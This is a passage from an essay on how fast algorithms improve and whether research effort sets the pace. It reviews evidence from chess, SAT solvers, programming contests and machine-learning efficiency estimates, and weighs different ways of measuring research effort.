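Grace estimated that algorithmic gains had been 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. This figure is rough because for chess and Go she had to estimate the gains from faster computers and subtract them, and for factoring she couldn't separate the two. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her figure "with low confidence". The sample probably also overstates algorithmic gains, since the physics data came from people making the case for large simulations, and mixed integer programming had attracted attention partly because it had sped up so much.

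Progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly smooth over periods of a few years. Progress was less even over shorter periods and on individual problems. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, but nearly all their progress after 2006 seems to have come in one jump in 2008, with a new version of the Rybka engine. Some releases of a mixed integer programming solver brought more than five times the gain of others. On individual SAT problems, two years of work could cut the solving time by anything from almost none to almost all of it, and reductions across that range were about equally common.

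Computer Go fits poorly with the idea that smooth progress requires many people. Most Go programs were written by one person, a pair or a university team, yet they improved steadily for three decades. However, the early ratings are partly guesses, and progress looks less steady in one series of matches against young human players. In those matches, the handicap that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then stayed the same for another three.

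The machine learning entry shows that a forecast based on falling returns can be badly wrong. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that vision and language software usually reached a plateau well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. She also quotes Yann LeCun on a 2012 image-recognition contest, in which a neural network had an error rate of 15% when everyone else's was about 25%. LeCun credited an established method, a very efficient program for graphics chips, and eight months of trying out tricks. Returns to the older vision and language methods may well have been falling, but that was little help in predicting progress in those fields, which deep learning went on to transform.

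Grace found effort harder to measure than results and collected little data on it, so her survey can't test whether effort sets the pace of progress. The similar rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms may still be a clue. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Overcoming Bias, suggests that decent ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful, with most of them hard to explore until computers improve. In that case, experiment compute could matter more than the number of researchers. One could test this by comparing algorithms for parallel hardware, which was still improving quickly, with algorithms that must run serially, on hardware whose speed gains had slowed.

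### Rare, large steps

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, assembled a much broader sample of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family all solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and counted an improvement when a new algorithm made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem, *n*.

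For example, one family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took about $n^3$ steps. Later ones took $n^2$, then $n \log n$, and by 1982 only $n$. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of about a million, 50,000 and 20. No algorithm can improve on the last one by this measure, because it has to read every number at least once.

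Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a problem that once took exponential time no longer did. The results depend heavily on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
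| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

This pattern fits the long-slog model poorly because there are few improvements to average over. Each family had only 1.44 on average after its first algorithm. If improvements arrive independently, the averaging formula gives a relative spread of at least 83% over a family's whole history, even if every improvement is the same size. The 113 families had 163 improvements in total, or about two a year since 1940. Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth progress of hardware.

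The pace also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the already known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy improvements may have run out, that some algorithms were already optimal, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods. Optimal algorithms don't fit Jones's equation very well. In the equation, gains get gradually harder forever, but the search for the largest sum reached an optimal algorithm in five years, and more effort could not have improved it further.

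### Why solvers can still improve smoothly

Theory can advance in large steps while practical performance improves smoothly, because the two are often measures of different things. According to an estimate in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), mixed integer programming solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year, not counting faster computers. The gain came from many sources, including better ways to simplify a problem before solving it, to rule out bad solutions and to guess good ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the progress of such solvers to decades of incremental improvements rather than any single technique.

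This 780,000-fold gain would count as zero by Sherry and Thompson's measure, because the improvements help with the problems people actually have, while the hardest imaginable problems still take exponential time.

Theoretical advances can also fail to help in practice. The ellipsoid method was a breakthrough because it guarantees a solution to a linear programming problem (one without the whole-number requirement) in a manageable number of steps. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of it has worked satisfactorily on a computer, while an older method without the guarantee has worked remarkably well. Such failures seem to be exceptions. When Sherry and Thompson counted the steps more fully for 65% of their algorithm families, the improvements were almost the same size as before.

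Averaging over problems smooths the record further. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) examines 21 years of steady solver progress and attributes the smoothness partly to a benchmark that combines many problems of varying difficulty. A discovery that transforms one kind of problem then moves the total only a little. (The head of a solver company designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to want large gains.)

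A single large improvement can even produce decades of smooth progress if it saves more computation on larger problems, as scale-dependent innovations in machine learning do, and people solve larger problems each year. For example, an algorithm that takes $n \log n$ steps instead of $n^2$ is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million.

Solvers don't always improve smoothly either. Grace cites a class of linear programming problems on which solvers became 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, then improved little up to 2011.

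### Effort and progress in a chess engine

Erdil and colleagues had unusually good data on both effort and results for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Between 2013 and 2024 its developers released many small updates and measured the gain in playing strength from each version to the next. Erdil and colleagues used the developers' data on how much extra thinking time helps to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, with about 100 Elo points equal to a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, the project's main system for testing changes.

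This is closer to a measure of experiments than of people. It was much less correlated with progress than the number of researchers is in the US economy, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate lambda and beta separately.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Beta | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| *r* | 0.83 | 0.15 |

On these figures, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. Over the period, efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. If tests kept growing at that rate, a forecaster who used the ratio as *r* would expect efficiency to keep growing by 55% a year. With an *r* of 0.83, efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 19% a year.

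Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which lambda is zero, so that effort has no effect. If effort had no effect, including it would improve the fit this much by chance only about 0.4% of the time. They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. These later data, about 50 observations, were about 16 times as probable under the model that included effort, an advantage of only about 6% per observation.

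The test also depended on where Erdil and colleagues split the data. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers started using a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues deliberately included this jump in the data used to fit the models. If it had fallen in the later data, whichever model happened to allow for larger surprises would have won.

The jump is a problem for the long-slog model because simulations of the fitted model rarely produced one like it, even though the model allows for heavy tails. Counting tests on Fishtest also leaves out earlier work done elsewhere on neural networks. Developers may have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

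### Returns in other software

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject and estimated *r* by Bayesian inference.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of *r* | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
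| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, efficiency here means how little experience the system needs, not how little compute.

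Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving but has a lower estimated *r*. Going by the figures, the number of authors working on vision with deep learning roughly doubled every year, while the number working on SAT grew by less than 10% a year. If the estimates are right, vision progressed quickly mainly because so many people joined the field.

The evidence for the SAT estimate is weak, however. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the underlying study, which ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that algorithms had contributed about as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues therefore used the usual doubling time for hardware, two years, as the doubling time for algorithms. Grace's contest data, which cover a shorter period, imply a doubling time of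 more than three years, which would reduce the ratio of growth rates from 4.2 to roughly 2.5.

All four intervals are wide enough to allow very different forecasts. If effort grew by 10% a year, the interval for linear programming would be consistent with long-run efficiency growth of about 2% to 34% a year. Even these intervals assume that the equation is correct and that counting published authors is the right way to measure effort.

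### When effort adds nothing to the fit

Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues used. Their best estimate of *r* was 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. But the estimate of lambda was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they couldn't rule out that it was zero. If effort had no effect, chance would improve the fit as much about 13% of the time. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, lambda was negative in six, which would mean that research slows progress.

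They concluded that the data give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. They think this strengthens the 2021 argument by Alexey Guzey and others that Bloom and colleagues' results depend on how one measures research.

This doesn't show that research has no effect. The same data can't rule out a lambda of 1 or 2 either, because effort and productivity rose almost in step. A measure can also fail the test because it counts the wrong people.

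The result weakens the case that gains get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues inferred rising difficulty because research effort rose sharply while growth did not. That inference works only if more effort would otherwise have produced faster growth. If lambda is zero, growth would have stayed the same however many researchers there were, so rising difficulty isn't needed to explain it. Gains could still get harder in a field where effort doesn't set the pace, but these data can't show that they do without assuming that effort speeds up growth.

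Erdil and colleagues think a measure of effort should beat the assumption that effort has no effect before anyone uses it to make predictions, but measures often fail this test. Only two of their six cases, Stockfish and the US economy, had enough data for the test, and only Stockfish passed. For the other four, they used priors that allowed only positive values of lambda, so their estimates could not have been zero.

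### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

None of these records directly shows how much progress came from small improvements and how much from large ones. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) could measure this in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* because they had every attempt, including the failures. Their data came from 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012, which drew 47,967 entries. Each contest set a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available. Once an entry was scored, everyone could see and copy its code.

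Miu and colleagues explain that the scores depended mainly on how well a program did the task and how fast it ran. To tell small changes from large ones, they compared the lines of code in each entry with those in the leading entry at the time. They used "tweak" for a close copy with a few changes and "leap" for a mostly different program.

About 6% of entries took the lead. Among these, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to one, but the average leap improved the score by 11 times as much (0.0033 against 0.0003 on a standardised scale). Multiplying the number of each by its average gain suggests that tweaks produced about 60% of the total gain and leaps about 40%. The split is approximate, partly because the averages are rounded. It also uses raw differences in score, which give more weight than proportional differences would to gains made early in a contest, when scores were poor.

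Most of the gain came from tweaks, but leaps contributed a large part of it, so both sides of the argument about small steps can find support here. Miu and colleagues found periods of stasis broken by large jumps, even though each contest had about 126 new leaders on average. The standard deviation of the gains was about ten times their mean, so the averaging formula gives a relative spread of about 90% for 126 improvements. This probably exaggerates the role of luck, since part of the variation comes from gains shrinking predictably as scores improve.

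Leaps were also risky, since among entries that failed to take the lead, the most original tended to do worst. Most contestants therefore worked on the current leading entry, and half of all entries were more than 90% similar to it. This plausibly led them to duplicate effort, and may also have led them to neglect approaches that needed more time to become competitive.

The leaps built on earlier work. A successful leap typically reused code from three recent entries, and its lines traced back to an average of 36 earlier entries. This fits Hanson's view that a big insight needs many small ones around it.

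A contest lasts only a week and attracts about 120 people, so it is at best a small model of a research field. The study compared entries, not contests of different sizes, so it can't show how much faster a larger group would have progressed. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* that most of the progress came from people who switched between copying and innovating, rather than mainly doing one or the other. Two contests with the same number of participants could therefore progress at quite different rates, depending on who took part.

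## How fast machine-learning algorithms improve, and where the gains come from

Estimates of algorithmic progress in machine learning range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A forecaster predicting progress from research effort has to fit the model to one of these rates. The forecaster also needs to know where the gains come from, because luck averages out only when progress has many separate sources.

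### Early estimates

The first widely used figure came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, the rate Cotra started from. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and found that the compute requirement fell faster, halving every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year).

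*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year. This became the standard figure. On updated data, the 95% range for the yearly reduction is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### Fitting a line at a fixed level of capability

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how quickly the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, did this for language models released from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend line for compute at each of several scores. The median line fell 16-fold a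 year, and an average of the lines, weighted by his own judgement, fell almost 60-fold.

The weighted average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which falls 30,000-fold a year and is based on six models released within seven months. Without that line, the average would be about 25-fold. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Scher estimates reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, though he points out that algorithms had not become ten times better in that week.

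Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that such a wide spread of results made the method unreliable. He first attributed the spread to Grok 3 and another model that had used an unusual amount of compute. When Scher left out both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted this, but still thought the method made recent models look better than they were, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and let them use more compute when they answer. The two ended up with similar forecasts for the following year, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and Shah about 13-fold.

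Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. Catching up can be much easier than leading, because developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A forecaster who cares about the most capable systems wants to know how much compute older methods would have needed to match them, but usually nobody has tried to match them with those methods.

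### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down an equation linking capability, compute and time, then estimate its parameters from many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale that covers a longer period than any one of them. Each of 179 models gets a capability score on this scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

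$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much capability a given percentage increase in compute adds, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. They had enough data on three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. This gives $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about sixfold a year.

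Small errors in *k* have large effects because *k* is in an exponent. The value of *k* was 0.20 for the Llama 2 family and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. With the same rise in *b*, those values would give progress of 4.4-fold and 12-fold a year. The actual estimates were further apart, at about fourfold and 20-fold, because when *k* is lower, compute also explains less of past progress and *b* explains more. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

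Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability differently, by how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To estimate how much of the growth compute could explain, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two model families. They attributed the rest to algorithms, and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

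This calculation is sensitive too. Suppose that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens tasks by *γ*%. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then

$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of task length and $g_C$ that of training compute. If task length doubles every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, a *γ* of 0.45 implies algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, while a *γ* of 0.35 implies 7.5-fold.

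### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative | Lines at fixed capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
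| Scher | Lines at fixed capability | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges for the 2024 study and for Whitfill and colleagues are 95% intervals, while Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall guess of 20-fold.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study measured only pre-training, while estimates based on benchmark scores include some gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Those gains can be large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving in training compute on science and maths benchmarks. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and the rates in the table are not adjusted for this.

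Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so all these estimates rest on little data. The 2024 study also had the weakness of assuming that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistical model attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if some companies use extra compute to make up for poor methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

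Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, calls this potentially devastating in his article for Epoch AI. His best guess is still about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He says a tenfold rate looks odd because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two models' designs are not that different.

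### Tracing the gains to particular ideas

The 2024 study implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which innovations accounted for that gain. The MIT FutureTech results on scale-dependent innovations come from this research.

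They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped older components into a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. A newer activation function had cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44, a better optimiser by 1.67, and moving the step that normalises the network's signals earlier by 1.87. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

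The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold saving from four changes made since 2017, but reversing all four at once lost only a 1.33-fold saving, less than a quarter of the prediction on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. A list of published improvements can therefore overstate how many independent sources progress has.

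At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenisers (which split text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To explain the gap, they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, process text one piece at a time and were often the leading language models before transformers. The error above the minimum that no model can avoid fell in proportion to $F^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $F^{-0.093}$ for modern transformers, where *F* is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute *F*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $F^{0.093/0.067}$, or about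 $F^{1.39}$. The transformer's compute advantage grows as $F^{0.39}$, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in *F*.

A transformer without the four later changes scaled almost as well as the modern one, so those changes probably reduce the compute needed by about the same proportion at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between larger models and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow equally. At large scale, the efficiency lost by following the old advice rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from published formulas, assuming that developers followed each recommendation while it was current.

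Extending these results to a typical budget for notable models in 2023 gives the following totals.

| Source | Compute efficiency gain | Share of total, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data and tokenisers, innovations missing from the study, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

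If these shares are right, averaging can't explain why progress looked smooth. Under the averaging argument, a total divided this unevenly would vary by chance about as much as the sum of two equal gains.

### Progress without new ideas

Growth in compute can explain the smoothness of measured progress. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs would have risen by about 63% a year even if nobody had improved the transformer. If compute had only doubled each year, the same research would have produced a measured gain of about 27% a year, less than half as much.

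The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises every year, but they are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so measured against those, the rate of progress is zero. A forecaster who extends the first trend may wrongly expect next year's models to need less compute than this year's for the same performance. The trend only reflects a gap with LSTMs that widens as the models grow.

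This is a serious problem for the claim that research effort sets the pace of progress. If most measured gains come from scaling up a few old ideas, hiring more researchers won't speed up those gains, and they will slow when companies stop increasing their training budgets. Research effort would still determine how soon someone finds the next idea as important as the transformer, but that is the kind of rare, large discovery that Yudkowsky expected, and averaging doesn't make it predictable.

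In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes concludes that the threefold figure is mostly an artefact of this kind. He imagines a world in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. On his reading, the 2024 study's method would report steady algorithmic progress in that world, even though the algorithms did not change after 2018.

A commenter wasn't sure that the study's method would find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. In principle it should, because the data include models of various sizes from each period. But compute and release date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

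### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The result about transformers comes from tiny models. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used fewer than $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Extrapolating from them to the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations covers about five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. Even with the curves fixed at their measured positions for $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain across this range, so the finding about their share is more secure than the estimate of the total. But all these variations assume that both curves continue as power laws.

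The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Estimates are smaller near the scale at which developers actually switched to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets, and the 2024 study found a gain of about 60-fold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. By any of these estimates, the transformer was worth several years of progress at the standard rate. The evidence for how much its advantage has grown since then is weaker.

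The study also stops at innovations from 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many later, untested techniques, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter thought gave about a twofold saving. Gundlach replied that these techniques were important but fell outside the period the study was meant to explain. The ablations may also have underestimated some of the changes that were tested, because scale-dependent innovations can look unimpressive in small experiments.

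### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the gain people attribute to algorithms comes from training data. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. He says their designs and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificially generated maths, code and multiple-choice questions.

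Millidge compares this to preparing a child intensively for an exam. The child does better on similar questions without becoming more able, which suggests benchmarks may overstate general progress. He says his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

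These gains overlapped as well. Multiplying them predicts a 44-fold saving in compute, but the newest recipe and dataset together reduced compute about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year (range 1.49 to 1.65). Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because separate effects of data and recipe explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the effects on benchmark scores can be additive even when the compute savings don't multiply.

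Their yearly rate is well below threefold, partly because the models were too small to benefit from many scale-dependent changes. They also left out artificially generated data and expert-written material. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile dataset did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers helped little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

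Work on data fits the long-slog model better than the invention of the transformer does. Companies can divide this work among many people and buy more of it. According to Millidge, Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars. The easy gains may also run out. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so much. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. New text from experts or other AI systems could add to the supply, but the test doesn't show how much it would help.

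Better data probably can't explain all the estimates. The 2024 study measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with that, although it can help a lot on benchmarks. Scale-dependent innovations therefore seem to explain the 2024 estimate better than data does, but data seems the better explanation for at least part of the faster rates based on benchmarks. In early 2026, Ho observed in Epoch AI that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which also suggests that better data contributed.

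### How far small improvements add up

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that leading companies often find improvements that raise efficiency about 1.2-fold, sometimes find one that doubles it, and very occasionally find one that raises it tenfold. He guesses that the total is about fourfold a year. Seven or eight of the small gains would produce that total, and about 13 would equal one tenfold gain.

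Byrnes suspects double counting, because some of these savings may only stop efficiency from falling. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outside observer sees only that the company bought more chips. Figures that a commenter compiled fit this account. In 2019, one project used 30% of a single chip's capacity, while in 2024 Meta used 38–43% across 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1. Years of engineering may have gone mainly into making larger clusters workable, which allows larger training runs but barely shows up as algorithmic progress.

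Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on training language models, estimates that the core learning method has improved at most about tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He treats data, long documents and hardware-specific optimisation separately, along with changes such as reasoning that he doesn't think an efficiency figure can capture.

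Byrnes checked this breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimisation and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. The total comes from real costs, but the split is his guess, chosen to show that his account is plausible.

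The nanoGPT speedrun shows small improvements more directly. In this public competition, which began in May 2024, people try to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The dataset and the target stay the same, so the gains can't come from better data or a larger model.

A commenter on Byrnes's post shared a statistical analysis of the records, summarized by Google's Gemini model. Training time fell roughly as a power of the number of records set, with an exponent of −0.80 up to about the twelfth record and −0.53 after that. The change coincided with a faster way of computing attention, the central operation in a transformer. With these exponents, doubling the number of records from three to six cut training time by 43%, while doubling it from 15 to 30 would cut training time by 31%. The 20th record alone would cut it by less than 3%, and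 the 50th by about 1%.

The shrinking percentage gains are what one would expect if people took the easy gains first, and they don't fit a power-law tail. In the random-search model with a normal distribution, speed would rise roughly with the square root of the number of records, which is close to what happened in the later part of the speedrun. The match may be a coincidence, because the speedrun combines many improvements while the model keeps only the best candidate.

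The records came at very uneven intervals, so smooth progress from one record to the next did not mean smooth progress over time. Some of the progress also didn't come from the competitors' own work, such as a 9% gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that the code runs on.

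## Research effort in machine learning: people, computing power and returns

An effort-based forecast needs both a rate of algorithmic progress and a measure of research effort, but machine learning has no agreed measure of effort. Depending on what one counts, effort has grown by about 7% a year or more than tripled every year.

### People, chips and money

Researchers who publish papers are the easiest to count. According to the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the number of authors working on a topic with progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. Research effort rose, but the rate of progress did not visibly rise with it.

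Like the data on US productivity, this record can't show whether researchers became less productive or whether adding more of them made no difference. Many benchmarks also have a maximum score, so progress on them must eventually slow.

Author counts give a student with one paper the same weight as a researcher who has spent a career at a leading laboratory, and they miss anyone who doesn't publish. Counting papers instead would probably show slower growth, because the average team behind an AI paper got larger between 1983 and 2023, according to *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*

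Forecasters can estimate research effort on the best models by counting staff at the companies that build them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that these companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. These totals include salespeople and lawyers, so they are a good guide to the growth in researchers only if researchers' share of staff stayed the same.

Computing power has grown slightly faster, and companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training runs of models it released.

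| Measure | Growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs and degrees in computing, 1970–2014 | About 7% a year | Few of these people work on AI |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold a year | Includes people who do no research |
| AI chips worldwide | 3.3-fold a year | Includes chips that serve customers |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools, six months to July 2026 | 100-fold in six months | Started from almost nothing |

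Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending:

$$g_I = s_L g_L + s_E g_E + s_K g_K$$

Here *L* is human researchers, *E* is experiment compute and *K* is the compute that runs AI systems doing research. Each input's weight is its share of spending, which assumes that companies try to get the most research for their money. They would then shift spending between inputs until an extra dollar on any of them bought the same amount of research. At that point, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times its share of spending. For example, if staff account for a third of the budget and experiment compute for the rest, doubling staff and quadrupling experiment compute multiplies effort by about 3.2. If companies misjudge what they need, the weights reflect their beliefs instead of the true value of each input.

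No company publishes the shares of its research spending that go to staff and to computing power. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. For the years before AI systems did much research, the shares hardly matter, because staff and chips both grew roughly threefold a year, and so did any weighted average of the two. One could also measure research effort by adjusting total research spending for prices, but nobody has built a suitable price index, which would have to combine wages with fast-falling compute prices.

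### Why papers double every ten years and computing every two

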